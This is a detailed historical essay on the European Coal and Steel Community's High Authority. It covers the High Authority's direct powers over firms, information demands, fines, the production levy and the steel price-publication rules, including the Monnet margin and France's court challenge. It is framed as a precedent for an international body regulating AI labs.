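# The High Authority's direct powers over coal and steel firms, and what such powers would mean for AI labs

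## What the High Authority was and what it could order firms to do

The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, which Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded by the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951. Nine people ran it from Luxembourg between August 1952 and July 1967, when the European Commission took over its powers. To supervise a common market in coal and steel, it could tax firms in the two industries, demand their figures, send inspectors and impose fines. In some circumstances it could also fix their prices or limit their output. These were direct powers, meaning that they could bind or penalise a firm without a national government first passing on the order. Most bodies founded by treaty have very little direct power, and instead address states, which then deal with the companies. The High Authority's record is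 therefore useful to anyone who wants an international body to give orders to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The Community grew out of a proposal by the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, on 9 May 1950. He wanted to put French and German coal and steel production under a common higher authority, within an organisation that other European countries could join. Coal and steel armed both countries, and his stated aim was to make a war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (CVCE, 1997). Schuman also hoped to change the fortunes of regions that had long produced munitions and had suffered most from them. The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* also presents the merging of economic interests as a way to raise living standards and as a first step towards a more united Europe.

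### The nine members and the bodies around them

The six governments chose eight of the High Authority's nine members by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Members served for six years and made decisions by majority vote, and no country could have more than two of them. They could not take instructions from a government or any other organisation. They also could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business while in office or for three years afterwards. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, English translation, 1951) sets out these rules.

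Seidel (2009), in *Supranational Ideals and Pragmatic Choices*, names the High Authority's first nine members. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind Schuman's proposal, was president, and Léon Daum was the other French member. Franz Etzel and Heinz Potthoff came from West Germany, Albert Coppé and Paul Finet from Belgium, Dirk Spierenburg from the Netherlands, Enzo Giacchero from Italy and Albert Wehrer from Luxembourg. Monnet wanted a very small staff, so the High Authority had few people of its own to use its wide formal powers over two large industries. In a passage of his memoirs that Seidel quotes, Monnet wrote that a few hundred European officials would be enough to set thousands of national experts to work.

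The Council consisted of one minister from each member state. The High Authority only had to consult it on some measures, but needed its consent for others and its unanimous vote for a few. Ordinary consent required a majority of the six states, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the ministers split evenly and the High Authority kept its proposal after a second reading, the votes of two such producers were enough. These rules came from a bargain. *Communauté européenne du charbon et de l'acier. Haute Autorité*, by archivists at the European University Institute, recounts that Monnet wanted extensive supranational powers, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg worked to keep important ones with the ministers.

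The Assembly had 78 delegates from the national parliaments. It debated the High Authority's annual report and could force all nine of the High Authority's members to resign by a two-thirds vote that also represented a majority of the Assembly's total membership. It had no part in orders to individual firms. The Court, which had seven judges, could annul the High Authority's acts, and firms could bring cases themselves. The High Authority also had to consult a Consultative Committee of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers before taking many of its market measures.

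Even with these checks, the High Authority had a more central role in decision-making than its successors did. Muñoz, in *Powers of the European Commission*, contrasts it with the two commissions the same six states created in 1957, one for the general common market and one for atomic energy. Under those later treaties, the commissions mainly proposed measures and the Council mainly decided on them. The single Commission that took office in 1967 inherited both sets of powers, but the coal and steel powers remained under their own treaty, which expired in 2002.

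### Three kinds of act, and the firms they reached

The High Authority could issue decisions, recommendations and opinions, which Article 14 defines. A decision was binding in every detail. A recommendation bound its recipient to an aim but let it choose the means. An opinion was not binding, with one exception for investment programmes that depended on forbidden subsidies or similar help. Article 15 required all three to state reasons. An individual decision, addressed to one firm, took effect when the firm received notice of it. A general decision took effect on publication for every firm it covered, without any national law to implement it.

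The High Authority often addressed recommendations to governments, but it could also address them to firms. If a firm undercut its rivals by paying abnormally low wages for its area, the High Authority could recommend a correction and fine the firm for ignoring it. It would also send a recommendation to a firm that misused a dominant position. If the firm did not comply, the High Authority could issue decisions setting its prices or production programme, after consulting the government concerned.

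Article 80 applies the treaty to firms engaged in coal or steel production in the European territories of the member states. Dealers were subject only to the rules on cartels and mergers, and those who sold only to households or small craft businesses were exempt even from these. An annex lists the products covered. In Legal Tools' *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, a later official English version with amendments up to 1995, the list includes iron ore, scrap, pig iron, rails and wire rod, but not steel tubes, forgings or finished wire. A works that rolled wire rod and then drew it into wire was therefore under the High Authority's jurisdiction for the rod but not for the wire. Only a unanimous Council could add to the list.

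Steel customers were also outside the High Authority's direct jurisdiction, but it could influence them through the firms that sold to them. It could make firms write its pricing rules into their conditions of sale. If a buyer broke those rules, it could restrict the firms' dealings with that buyer and, for repeated breaches, cut the buyer off from the market for a time. Its merger powers reached furthest beyond the two industries, because they applied to anyone who took control of a coal or steel firm, including private individuals.

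In ordinary times, the High Authority could require a firm to supply information, publish its prices, stay out of cartels, ask permission for mergers and pay a levy on its production. Stronger orders required special circumstances. The High Authority could set maximum prices after consulting the Council and the Consultative Committee, and minimum prices if a manifest crisis (the treaty's term for a severe slump in demand) existed or was imminent. It could impose production quotas only in such a crisis and with the Council's consent. During a serious shortage, it could draw up manufacturing programmes that firms had to carry out, but only based on priorities the Council had set unanimously.

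Article 5 underlies these conditions and commits the Community to "limited direct intervention". Its normal tools were to be information, consultation, general objectives and finance for investment. The 1951 English text allows direct action on production and the market only when circumstances make it "absolutely necessary", while the later version has the milder "only when circumstances so require". Article 57 adds that, for production, the High Authority should prefer indirect means, such as working with governments to influence demand. The High Authority's powers were strong but narrow, and it could not extend them by itself. If it needed a power that the drafters had not foreseen, Article 95 required the Council to agree unanimously to both the measure and any penalty attached to it.

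### From a demand for information to the collection of a fine

The High Authority usually needed information from firms before it could enforce its rules, and Article 47 of CVCE's text of the 1951 treaty let it gather whatever its work required. It would normally go through the producers' associations, provided that these gave workers and consumers a voice. When it wanted an answer from a particular firm, it could issue a decision demanding one. Article 47 penalized firms that evaded obligations arising from a decision or knowingly supplied false information, so a firm could ignore an informal letter without penalty. The High Authority had to keep a firm's business relations and cost breakdown secret, and the firm could sue if a leak caused damage.

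The High Authority could also check the answers firms gave. Article 47 let it have "the necessary verifications carried out", and Article 86 gave its inspectors the same powers in each country as that country's own tax officials. The High Authority had to notify the state of the visit and of the inspectors' status, and national officials could assist if either the state or the High Authority asked. It did not need the state's permission, so this was direct power in the full sense. Because the inspectors' powers depended on national law, they might be able to do more in one member state than in another. The limits of these powers came into dispute when a steelmaker in Brescia refused to open its accounts.

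If the firm still refused, or the inspectors found an offence, the High Authority could impose a fine or a daily penalty payment (a sum that grew each day the firm failed to comply). Under Article 36, it only had to give the firm an opportunity to present its views first. The High Authority had made the demand and also set the penalty, with no separate tribunal at this stage and no vote by the Council or the firm's own government. If the firm was already facing proceedings at home for the same act, the High Authority could wait for the outcome, and then had to take it into account.

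A firm had one month under Article 33 to ask the Court to annul an individual decision that concerned it, on any of four grounds: that the High Authority had no competence, had committed a serious procedural fault, had violated the treaty or a rule of law relating to its application, or had abused its power. The judges could review the High Authority's assessment of economic facts only if the applicant alleged an abuse of power or a clear misreading of the law. A firm could challenge a general decision only for an abuse of power that affected it.

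Appeals against fines were broader. Article 36 gave the Court "general jurisdiction" in the 1951 translation, or "unlimited jurisdiction" in Legal Tools' later version, so the judges were not confined to the four grounds of annulment. The firm could also use all four grounds to challenge the rule it was accused of breaking, even if that rule was a general decision. So a firm that thought a general decision was unlawful, but could not allege an abuse of power, had a reason to disobey it, wait for the fine and challenge the decision on appeal.

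A firm that waited to comply while it appealed took a risk, because an appeal did not suspend the decision. The Court could order a suspension if the firm persuaded it that the circumstances called for one. The drafters made an exception for orders to break up a merger, which were suspended automatically on appeal.

If a firm did not pay a fine, Article 91 let the High Authority withhold any money it owed the firm, up to the unpaid amount. Otherwise the High Authority depended on Article 92, which made decisions imposing financial obligations on firms "executory", meaning that the creditor could enforce them without first suing for a judgment. Enforcement followed the ordinary legal procedures of the state concerned, once that state had attached its writ of execution. The state attached the writ with "no other formality than the certification of the authenticity" of the decision, and each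 government designated a minister to handle this. Only the Court could suspend enforcement. Under Article 44, the Court's own judgments were enforced in the same way.

The minister could check only that the document was genuine, not whether the fine was fair. Britain joined after the High Authority's time, but its rules show how a state might arrange this. *The European Communities (Enforcement of Community Judgments) Order 1972* (1972) expressly covers decisions under Articles 44 and 92 of the coal and steel treaty. According to its *Explanatory Note*, the Secretary of State appended an order for enforcement and the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) registered the decision, after which it had the force of that court's own judgment.

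The wording of Article 92 limited the High Authority in two ways. It could impose a debt on a firm, but it had no bailiffs and relied on national authorities to collect the money. A government that withheld its writ would have broken the treaty, but the remedy was against the government and would not recover the money from the firm. Article 92 also covered only financial obligations. An order to produce a ledger was binding, but the High Authority could not send anyone to seize the ledger under that article and could only impose financial penalties for refusal. The treaty gave it stronger powers over unlawful mergers. It could itself suspend the voting and other rights attached to the acquired assets, have the courts appoint a receiver, or organise a forced sale.

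### How much a firm could lose

Each chapter of the treaty sets its own basis for the maximum fine. The maximum for a price offence depends on the value of the sales, and for a merger offence on the value of the assets.

| What the firm had to do | Maximum fine | Maximum daily penalty payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supply true information and accept checks (Article 47) | 1% of annual turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
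| Use only its own funds for an investment after a binding unfavourable opinion (Article 54) | The sums spent in breach | None |
| Keep to its production quota (Article 58) | The value of the irregular production | None |
| Carry out production and deliveries ordered in a shortage (Article 59) | Twice the value of what it failed to produce or deliver, or diverted | None |
| Follow the price rules (Article 64) | Twice the value of the irregular sales; double that for a second offence | None |
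| Stay out of cartels (Article 65) | Twice the turnover on the products concerned; up to 10% of annual turnover if the aim was to restrict production, technical development or investment | Twice the turnover on the products concerned; up to 20% of daily turnover in the same cases |
| Obey the merger rules (Article 66) | 3% of the assets' value for withholding information; 10% for merging without permission or seeking it with false information; 15% for a coal or steel firm that took part in an unlawful merger | 0.1% of the assets' value for failing to undo the merger |
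| Follow a recommendation on wages (Article 68) | Twice the labour costs saved | Twice the labour costs saved |

Turnover in this table means turnover on coal and steel products only, as Article 82 specifies. A conglomerate with a small steelworks therefore faced the same maximum penalty for withholding data as an independent steelworks of the same size. The 10% maximum for merging without permission increased by a twenty-fourth each month, starting twelve months after the deal and ending when the High Authority established the violation. A buyer who hid a merger for three years faced a maximum of 20%.

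A firm with an annual coal and steel turnover of 365 million, in any currency, averages 1 million a day. If it withholds data, it can be fined up to 1% of annual turnover, or 3.65 million, and charged a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or 50,000. At the maximum rate, the daily penalties add up to the maximum fine after 73 days. That period is the same for a firm of any size, because both ceilings are percentages of the same turnover. After a year of refusal, the daily penalties alone total 18.25 million, or 5% of annual turnover.

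Now suppose the same firm has made irregular sales worth 10 million, for instance at secret discounts. It risks a fine of up to 20 million, or up to 40 million for a second offence. If the firm knows its books would prove a first offence, it can compare that 20 million with the maximum fine of 3.65 million for withholding data. The daily penalty payment closes the gap slowly. Even if the High Authority imposed both the maximum fine for withholding data and the maximum daily payment, the firm would have to hold out for 327 days before refusal cost it as much as the price offence. These are maximums, and the High Authority could impose far less. Still, the arithmetic suggests that its powers were weakest in getting information, on which everything else depended.

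### The weaker procedure against governments

No fine in the table applied to a member state. If a government broke the treaty, the High Authority had to use Article 88. It invited the government to comment, recorded the failure in a reasoned decision and set a deadline. The government then had two months to go to the Court. If it missed the deadline or lost its case, the High Authority could withhold payments it owed the state. It could also take, or let the other states take, measures that departed from the common market's ban on tariffs, quotas and discrimination. Each of these steps needed a two-thirds majority in the Council. If they failed, the High Authority brought the matter before the Council.

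A dispute over lorry freight rates shows how much weaker this was than a decision against a firm. Article 70 of the treaty requires that transport rates for coal and steel "shall be published or brought to the knowledge of the High Authority". Road hauliers produced neither coal nor steel, so the High Authority accepted that it could reach them only through governments. In August 1958 it wrote to all six governments, offering three ways to comply. The Dutch government adopted its own version of the third, under which hauliers reported each contract after concluding it. In February 1959 the High Authority issued a decision declaring all six states in default and allowing only the first two options.

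Italy asked the Court to suspend that decision while its case was pending. In *Italian Republic v High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community* (1959), the President of the Court refused because there was nothing yet to suspend. Under Article 88, the High Authority could only find that a government had failed to meet its obligations and set a time limit for it to comply. It could not adopt sanctions until the Court had dismissed the government's action. A firm that appealed against a fine, by contrast, had to pay in the meantime unless the Court ordered otherwise.

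The Dutch government then won outright in *Netherlands v High Authority* (1960). The Court annulled the decision because it did far more than record a failure. The High Authority had used Article 88 to make new rules on a subject where the treaty gave it no power to do so. It had also faulted the Dutch for rejecting its preferred methods, when the proper question was whether they had reached the objective, and it had not given them a proper chance to comment first. The judges called Article 88 the "ultima ratio", the last resort against the "inertia and resistance" of member states, and insisted on reading it strictly. The procedure looks weak beside the fines on firms, but the judges observed that it went far beyond any means classical international law had offered for holding states to their obligations.

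## The levy on coal and steel production

The High Authority taxed coal and steel firms directly, so it did not rely on governments for its income. Each month a firm declared how many tonnes it had produced and paid a small percentage of their average value. Firms dealt with this power more regularly than with any of the High Authority's other direct powers, and most paid with little apparent resistance. Governments were more troublesome, because they tried to influence the rate from the first discussion onwards, although they had no formal say over rates up to 1%.

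Article 49 of the 1951 treaty, in CVCE's text, gave the High Authority two main sources of money, levies and borrowing. Article 50 limited the levy to funding administration, aid for workers displaced by new technology, research, and any payments on the High Authority's loans and guarantees that other receipts did not cover. The High Authority could set any rate up to 1%, but needed a two-thirds majority in the Council to go higher. It also had to consult the Council on how to assess and collect the levy, but did not need the Council's consent.

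The ministers tested this division at their second meeting, in December 1952. According to the minutes of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) Special Council of Ministers (1952), the West German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, asked whether the High Authority wanted to discuss the amount of the levy. Monnet replied that he would discuss it openly but not formally consult the Council, because the amount was the High Authority's responsibility. Erhard objected that the levy would compete with national taxes and could affect prices. The French industry minister, Jean-Marie Louvel, thought it made little sense to discuss the method without knowing the amount. Monnet answered that the treaty's negotiators had wanted the Council to intervene only if the levy exceeded 1%, and that if a 1% levy could disrupt a country's economy, its coal and steel industries must already be in serious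 trouble. The ministers got a committee of experts, but Monnet wanted it to deal only with assessment and collection. The High Authority adopted the levy on 23 December, at a rate that would rise to 0.9%.

### Working out what a firm owed

Article 50 required the High Authority to tax products on their average value and, as far as possible, to avoid taxing the same value twice. Pierre Uri, an economist who worked with Monnet, told the ministers that the planners had rejected two methods. Taxing only goods that left the coal and steel sector would have meant checking where every product went. Fully calculating the value added at each stage would have forced firms to keep extra accounts, for very little gain in accuracy at such a low rate.

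*High Authority Decision No 2-52 ECSC* (1952) sets out the simpler method that the planners chose. It divides the taxable products into six groups: brown-coal briquettes and semi-coke, hard coal, pig iron not used for ingots, ingots of Thomas steel (made by a process suited to phosphorus-rich ore), other steel ingots, and finished products. Special steels were exempt. For each group, the High Authority calculated an average value per tonne across the Community, using prices at the works. It then subtracted the value of the taxed products that normally went into making a tonne, such as the coal used to make steel. The levy was a percentage of what remained. If a product's average value changed by 10%, the High Authority had to revise the scale.

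Two firms that sold the same product at different prices owed the same amount per tonne. Uri's reason was that the levy should not widen existing price differences. Charging them equally also let the High Authority calculate a firm's bill without seeing its invoices.

The ECSC High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953) estimates what a full year's levy at 0.9% would raise, based on 1952 output and prices. Thomas steel would bring in $9.7 million on 23.0 million tonnes of ingots, or about 42 cents a tonne, which at 0.9% implies a taxable value of roughly $47 a tonne after deductions. Hard coal would bring in $23.7 million on 211.9 million tonnes, or about 11 cents a tonne on a taxable value of some $12.40. Finished products owed about 22 cents a tonne. A works that rolled its own Thomas ingots would have paid this in addition to the 42 cents for each tonne of ingots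 it used.

By the 20th of each month, a firm had to send the High Authority's Levy Office a return for each of its establishments, covering the previous month's output. The firm calculated the levy itself by multiplying its tonnages by the published scale. It had to pay by the 25th into an account that the High Authority had opened in the firm's country.

Article 50 allowed a surcharge of up to 5% for each quarter's delay. *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952) set a milder one, adding 1% on the fifth day of the month after payment fell due and another 1% for each further month. A mine that produced 100,000 taxable tonnes in July 1953, when the levy rate reached 0.9%, would have owed about $11,200 by 25 August. If it missed that date, its debt would have grown by $112 on 5 September and by the same amount each month after that. The surcharge came to 12% a year, while long-term loans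 in most of the six countries cost 8% to 10% and sometimes more, so paying late usually cost slightly more than borrowing.

### Payment, arrears and production data

Collecting the levy required very few staff. The ECSC High Authority's *Activities of the Community* (1953) reports that four people worked in the levy office, with accounting machines, and that 20 banks across the six countries received the payments. On 11 January 1953, the office asked 574 mines and 434 iron and steel firms to declare their output for the last quarter of 1952, on which they owed no levy. The High Authority made the request under Article 47, its general power to demand information, to find out what difficulties firms would have with the form. It then sent them an explanatory circular and a specimen return.

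The first receipts suggest that almost all firms paid. The estimate of $52 million a year at 0.9% implies about $1.44 million a month at the opening rate of 0.3%. The High Authority received $1.51 million on January's production and a provisional $1.35 million on production in February, a shorter month. The comparison is rough because the estimate used the previous year's output and prices, but widespread refusal would have made the receipts noticeably lower. By the end of January 1954, the levy had raised $43.0 million. West Germany paid 47% of this, France and the Saar 30%, Belgium 11%, and the other three countries together 12% (ECSC, 1954).

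Gerlach (1977), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Budgets*, gave the European Parliament more detailed figures on arrears from the audit for 1975, when the Commission ran the levy. The levy brought in 70.2 million units of account from 431 firms. Late payments came to 4.3 million, about 6% of receipts and considerably more than in 1974. Most of the late payers were Italian and British steel firms. They paid late partly because they were short of cash in the slump and partly because of technical difficulties and misread rules. The Commission carried out 35 checks on firms and found undeclared tonnage on which a further 83,238 units were due, roughly 0.1% of the year's levy. The auditor considered the collection arrangements satisfactory. The checks were too few to show how much output went undeclared elsewhere, but the audit points more to difficulty in paying than to opposition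 to the levy.

Firms also had reasons to report honestly. Uri told the ministers in 1952 that a firm would gain little by understating its production, because the High Authority might later use the same figures to share out raw materials in a shortage or set quotas in a crisis. A steelworks that hid a tonne of Thomas ingots saved 42 cents but risked a smaller allocation later. A firm that exaggerated its output in the hope of a larger quota had to pay more levy. Firms that knowingly sent in false figures also risked a fine.

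The returns gave the High Authority a monthly record of each establishment's tonnage by product, so it did not have to ask firms one by one or rely on national ministries. The record contained nothing about a firm's prices, costs or customers. This information was more sensitive than tonnage, and firms did not have to reveal it to pay the levy.

### Borrowing against future levies

Monnet wanted the levy mainly as security for loans. The High Authority could borrow money and lend it to firms, or guarantee loans they raised elsewhere. Article 51 allowed it to use borrowed money only for lending. If repayments from firms did not cover what it owed, it could draw on its reserve fund and then on the levy. Lenders therefore had a claim backed by a tax on two large industries, and the High Authority could borrow without a government guarantee.

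The High Authority moved quickly to a levy rate close to the ceiling because it wanted to borrow. Monnet told the ministers that lenders would trust it only if it could show that it had put the treaty's financial provisions into effect. The High Authority made the same argument in January 1953, adding that the American rate for long-term loans was about 4%, far below the rates in most member states. It expected the first half-year of levies to provide a guarantee fund of about $6 million, after it had paid its running costs and begun to repay the governments' start-up advances.

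The High Authority received its first loan, $100 million from the United States government, in April 1954. According to De Feo's *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU* (2015), three quarters of the money went to industrial investment and a quarter to workers' housing. The High Authority did not try to replace ordinary finance, and limited its loans to 30% of the cost of an investment. It lent the money on without commission, apart from bank charges of 0.25%, and firms paid much lower interest than they would have in most of the six countries. In 1958 it raised its third public loan in the United States. The ECSC High Authority's *ECSC financial report for the year 1958* mentions the volume of firms' credit applications that year, and explains that Community markets were still expensive and not ready for international bonds.

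According to Gerlach, the Community had borrowed 2.59 billion units of account by the end of 1975, about 37 times that year's levy. It had 2.03 billion of the borrowed funds out on loan, including 1.33 billion to iron and steel firms for industrial investment.

A firm that obtained a loan could easily save more in interest than it paid in levy. One percentage point less interest on $1 million saves $10,000 a year, as much as the levy on about 90,000 tonnes of coal at the 1953 peak rate. A firm that hoped to borrow therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the High Authority, which could also take the firm's investment plans into account. It is hard to know how much this encouraged firms to pay promptly. They had to pay whether or not they received a loan, and a charge of less than 1% may have been too small to dispute.

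### How the rate came down

CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate* lists the rates from 1953 until the treaty expired in 2002. None exceeded 0.9%, so the High Authority and the Commission never needed the Council's permission for a higher levy.

| From | Rate |
|---|---|
| January 1953 | 0.30% |
| March 1953 | 0.50% |
| May 1953 | 0.70% |
| July 1953 | 0.90% |
| July 1955 | 0.70% |
| January 1956 | 0.45% |
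| July 1957 | 0.35% |
| July 1961 | 0.30% |
| July 1962 | 0.20% |
| July 1965 | 0.25% |
| July 1967 | 0.30% |
| January 1972 | 0.29% |
| January 1980 | 0.31% |
| January 1991 | 0.29%, then 0.02 points less each year to 0.17% in 1997 |
| January 1998 | 0% |

In its January 1953 report, the High Authority described the levy as the first form of international tax and stressed that it could collect the money without government interference. Max Kohnstamm, who was its Secretary, wrote in *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1957) that taxing firms was among the "governmental" powers that the treaty had given it. With this income, the High Authority did not have to ask six finance ministries for a budget each year, and none of them could punish it by withholding a contribution. It still needed governments to let it move the money between countries, which Article 52 obliged them to do.

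Despite this legal independence, the High Authority began to defer to other institutions on the levy. Before the first cut, in 1955, it obtained the Council's agreement, although less than three years earlier Monnet had refused to consult the ministers formally on the amount. De Feo links its growing caution to the defeat of the European Defence Community, a plan for a common army. After that, the High Authority thought governments were reluctant to give up more sovereignty, and it preferred to consult them too much rather than too little. The Assembly, which had not been informed, accused it of surrendering its independence. From 1957 the High Authority also consulted the Assembly before setting the rate. In 1961 it planned to keep the levy at 0.35%, but it set the rate at 0.30%, as a large majority of the parliamentary budget committee wanted.

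Some of the fall might have happened without pressure, since the High Authority had set the initial rate high to establish its credit and had begun to borrow by 1954. But it had also let two bodies with no formal vote on the rate take a regular part in setting it.

Coal firms obtained a different concession. They owed the levy when they produced coal, even if they could not sell it, and unsold coal piled up at the mines when demand was weak. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 4-59* (1959) amended the collection rules, and the European Commission's *Decision No 2854/72/ECSC* (1972) relied on the amended rules to let coal firms postpone payment according to the tonnage they had in stock. Deferred payments rose from 0.22 million units of account at the end of 1974 to 1.27 million at the end of 1975. In 1976 and 1977 the European Parliament asked the Commission to tax sales instead of production,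 or else to delay collection by a few months. Commissioner Claude Cheysson rejected the delay because it might damage the Community's ability to borrow.

The most serious test of the taxing power was the 1978 budget, which had a deficit of about 32 million units of account. Raising the levy from 0.29% to 0.38% was one way to cover it, but the European Parliament unanimously opposed the increase because the industry was in crisis. The governments paid a special contribution of 32 million instead, and the general Community budget provided another 13 million. Parliament later complained repeatedly that relying on such contributions endangered the coal and steel budget's autonomy. De Feo points out that the Commission could have raised the rate on its own authority, and that by not doing so it let the Council regain some power over the budget.

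## Published price lists, hidden discounts and fines

The levy returns showed the High Authority how much a steelworks produced, but not what its customers paid. To police prices, it relied on a separate rule requiring every coal and steel firm to publish a price list and keep to it. The rule caused few difficulties in coal, but steel firms began to give discounts outside their lists almost at once. The High Authority could have fined them, but it relaxed the rule instead. France and Italy challenged the change in court and won on the main point.

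Article 60 of the Treaty of Paris bans firms from competing unfairly and from discriminating by applying different terms to comparable transactions. To enforce the ban, it requires them to publish their price lists and conditions of sale "to the extent and in the manner prescribed by the High Authority". The court case later depended on how that phrase was interpreted. The High Authority prescribed the details for coal and iron ore in February 1953 and for steel on 2 May, the day after the common market in steel opened.

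### What the rules required

The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 31-53 of 2 May 1953* (1953) required a steel firm to list a basic price for each category of product, along with its extra charges for size, quality and delivery, its discounts to dealers and users, its terms of payment and any taxes. Extras could make up a large part of the final price of a special order, so a firm that published only its basic prices could have hidden a discount in the extras.

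A new or changed price list took effect no sooner than five clear days after the firm had sent a printed copy to the High Authority. The firm also had to give the list to anyone interested who asked for it. Buyers could then calculate the exact cost of an order and compare suppliers, and officials could check invoices against the list.

The companion decision, the ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 30-53 of 2 May 1953* (1953), defined the practices that counted as discrimination. Its main rule barred sellers from adding anything to their listed terms or taking anything off them. Other rules closed ways around this. A seller could not give a favoured customer longer to pay without raising the price to match, or charge a customer for a tax from which the sale was exempt. It could not vary its terms according to a buyer's nationality or location within the Community. A discount based on a buyer's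 total purchases from several suppliers had to count purchases from firms in all six countries, because earlier national schemes had rewarded buyers for staying with domestic producers. Sellers could still give discounts for large orders placed with them.

The exception was alignment, which let a firm match a rival's list price plus transport. Suppose a firm has a list price of 100 and would charge a distant customer 12 for transport, for a total of 112. A rival closer to the customer lists the same product at 103 and charges 2 for transport, for a total of 105. The first firm may quote 105, which leaves it with 93 after transport, but quoting 104 would break the rule. To charge less than the rival, it would have to publish a lower list price, which its other customers could then claim too.

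The High Authority explained the purpose of price alignment in *Establisment of the common market for steel* (1953), a report in the papers of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). It wanted firms to be able to sell in each other's home areas, so that none had a local monopoly. It also foresaw that one firm could publish a low price for a product it did not make, so that a second firm, acting with the first, could "match" that price for selected customers. Firms could therefore list only products they made.

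### How steel firms left their lists

The new system started in a falling market. The export price of merchant steel, such as ordinary bars and sections, had dropped from $130 a ton in February 1952 to $84 in March 1953. Governments had controlled steel prices in all six countries for 15 years or more, so few sellers had much experience setting their own.

*Opinion of Mr Lagrange — Case 1/54 France v High Authority* (Lagrange, 1954) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Maurice Lagrange was the Court's Advocate General, who gave the judges an independent opinion before they decided a case. He told them that the producers in each country had clearly agreed on their prices before publishing them. Some listed prices above what seemed normal, and some French list prices were higher than those in force at the time. Firms then sold for considerably less than their list prices but did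 not publish new ones, probably because they feared that cutting prices openly would make them fall faster.

Hidden discounts were hard to police, partly because the High Authority could expect little help from buyers. A customer who had paid less than the list price had no reason to report the seller. He could also keep his bargain, since a sale that broke the price rules was still a valid contract under national law and only the seller faced a penalty. The High Authority could hardly ask firms to declare their discounts either, because every discount was an offence. Lagrange remarked that a public authority cannot require people to declare their own infringements.

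For eight months the High Authority fined no firms for departing from their price lists and brought no case against the suspected price agreements, although the treaty banned cartels. According to Alter and Steinberg's *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007), it admitted in a 1954 report that breaking the price rules was more the norm than the exception.

### The Monnet margin

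On 7 January 1954, after consulting the Council and the Consultative Committee, the High Authority adopted three related decisions. Decision 2/54 allowed a steel firm to charge prices that differed from its published list by an average of up to 2.5% in either direction. If the average difference was larger, the firm had to publish a new list. People in the trade called a reduction within this range the "Monnet discount", after the High Authority's president, and historians usually call the range the Monnet margin.

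Decision 1/54 changed the definition of discrimination accordingly. A sale that departed from the price list still counted as discrimination unless the seller could prove either that the list did not cover that kind of sale or that it had made the same change in all comparable transactions. Decision 3/54 required firms to report twice a month on their average, largest and smallest deviations from the list.

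A firm calculated the average separately for each category of product, over all its transactions in the preceding 60 days. It left out sales whose exceptional characteristics put them outside the categories in its list. The table shows how this worked for a firm with a list price of 100 that made ten sales of equal size in the period.

| Prices charged in the ten sales | Average deviation | New list required? |
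|---|---|---|
| All at 97.5 | 2.5% | No |
| All at 97 | 3% | Yes |
| Nine at 98, one at 95 | 2.3% | No |
| Nine at 99.5, one at 80 | 2.45% | No |

The last row shows the kind of case that worried the Italian government, which argued that a modest average could conceal a discount of 15% or 20% for a single customer. Lagrange (1954), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Lagrange*, disagreed. A firm that often gave such discounts would soon exceed the average, and even one would appear in its report as the largest deviation. The firm would then have to show that it had offered 80 to every comparable buyer, and in this example it had not. It might avoid the report by calling the sale exceptional, but the High Authority would then need to do a special check. Lagrange thought the High Authority should have required firms to declare exceptional sales as well.

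Averaging deviations over 60 days also let firms delay publishing a price cut. If a firm sold the same tonnage every day and cut its price from 100 to 95, it would reach the 2.5% limit after 30 days, so it could keep the cut off its list for a month. A cut to 90 would reach the limit after 15 days. The High Authority wanted some delay of this kind. In a notice published with the decisions, it explained that firms could use the margin to deal with temporary fluctuations and find out whether a change in the market would last. Publishing a price committed a firm to it, and the High Authority saw no point in forcing firms to do so when a dip might be brief.

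The High Authority had other reasons for allowing a margin. Strict publication helped producers act together to stop prices falling, since each could see at once if another had cut its prices. One member of the High Authority said that under the old rules it would have become "the cartel police". A margin would let firms compete a little without announcing it. Once some deviations were legal, the High Authority could also demand figures on them, which its officials could check. In Lagrange's view, it could legally have attacked the price agreements directly, but these probably involved every steel firm in the Community. Prosecuting them all would have been "a sort of declaration of war on producers" just as the common market opened.

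### France and Italy go to court

The French and Italian governments and two Italian steel associations each asked the Court to annul the three decisions. Some of the people who had designed the Community were now on opposing sides. Carret (2023), in *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition*, notes that France's lawyer, Paul Reuter, had devised the Community's institutions as a member of Monnet's team. Lagrange had helped to draft the treaty's provisions on the Court.

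France argued that publication and equal treatment were inseparable. The treaty obliged firms to publish their prices so that buyers, competitors and officials could see whether they treated customers alike, and nobody could see this if the real price varied within a hidden range. Nor could a firm align its price with a competitor's if it did not know what the competitor charged. And if a seller could change its price continuously, two buyers could complain of discrimination only if they had bought at the same moment. France also argued that the High Authority had misused its powers by using the publication rules to lower prices and weaken a cartel, when the treaty provided separate powers for both.

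Lagrange advised the Court to dismiss the action. He found the wording of Article 60 inconclusive and turned to the purpose of the treaty, which was to create a market where prices could adjust freely. He reasoned that publication was a means to this end, and that complete publication had worked against it in the steel market of 1953. He therefore read the words "to the extent" as giving the High Authority some discretion over how much firms had to publish. On alignment, he accepted the High Authority's evidence that firms were matching their rivals' actual prices, which they learned from customers' offers and from the trade.

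In *France v ECSC High Authority*, the judges disagreed with him about the margin and held that the duty to publish allowed no exception. A firm had to publish its exact prices, not average or approximate ones, before it sold anything. The High Authority could decide which details a list should contain, but the words "to the extent" did not let it authorise firms to disregard their lists. Firms also could not satisfy the treaty by reporting their prices only to the High Authority, because the lists had to be available to anyone interested. CVCE's *First judgment of the Court of Justice of the ECSC, Case 1/54* reproduces pages of the ruling.

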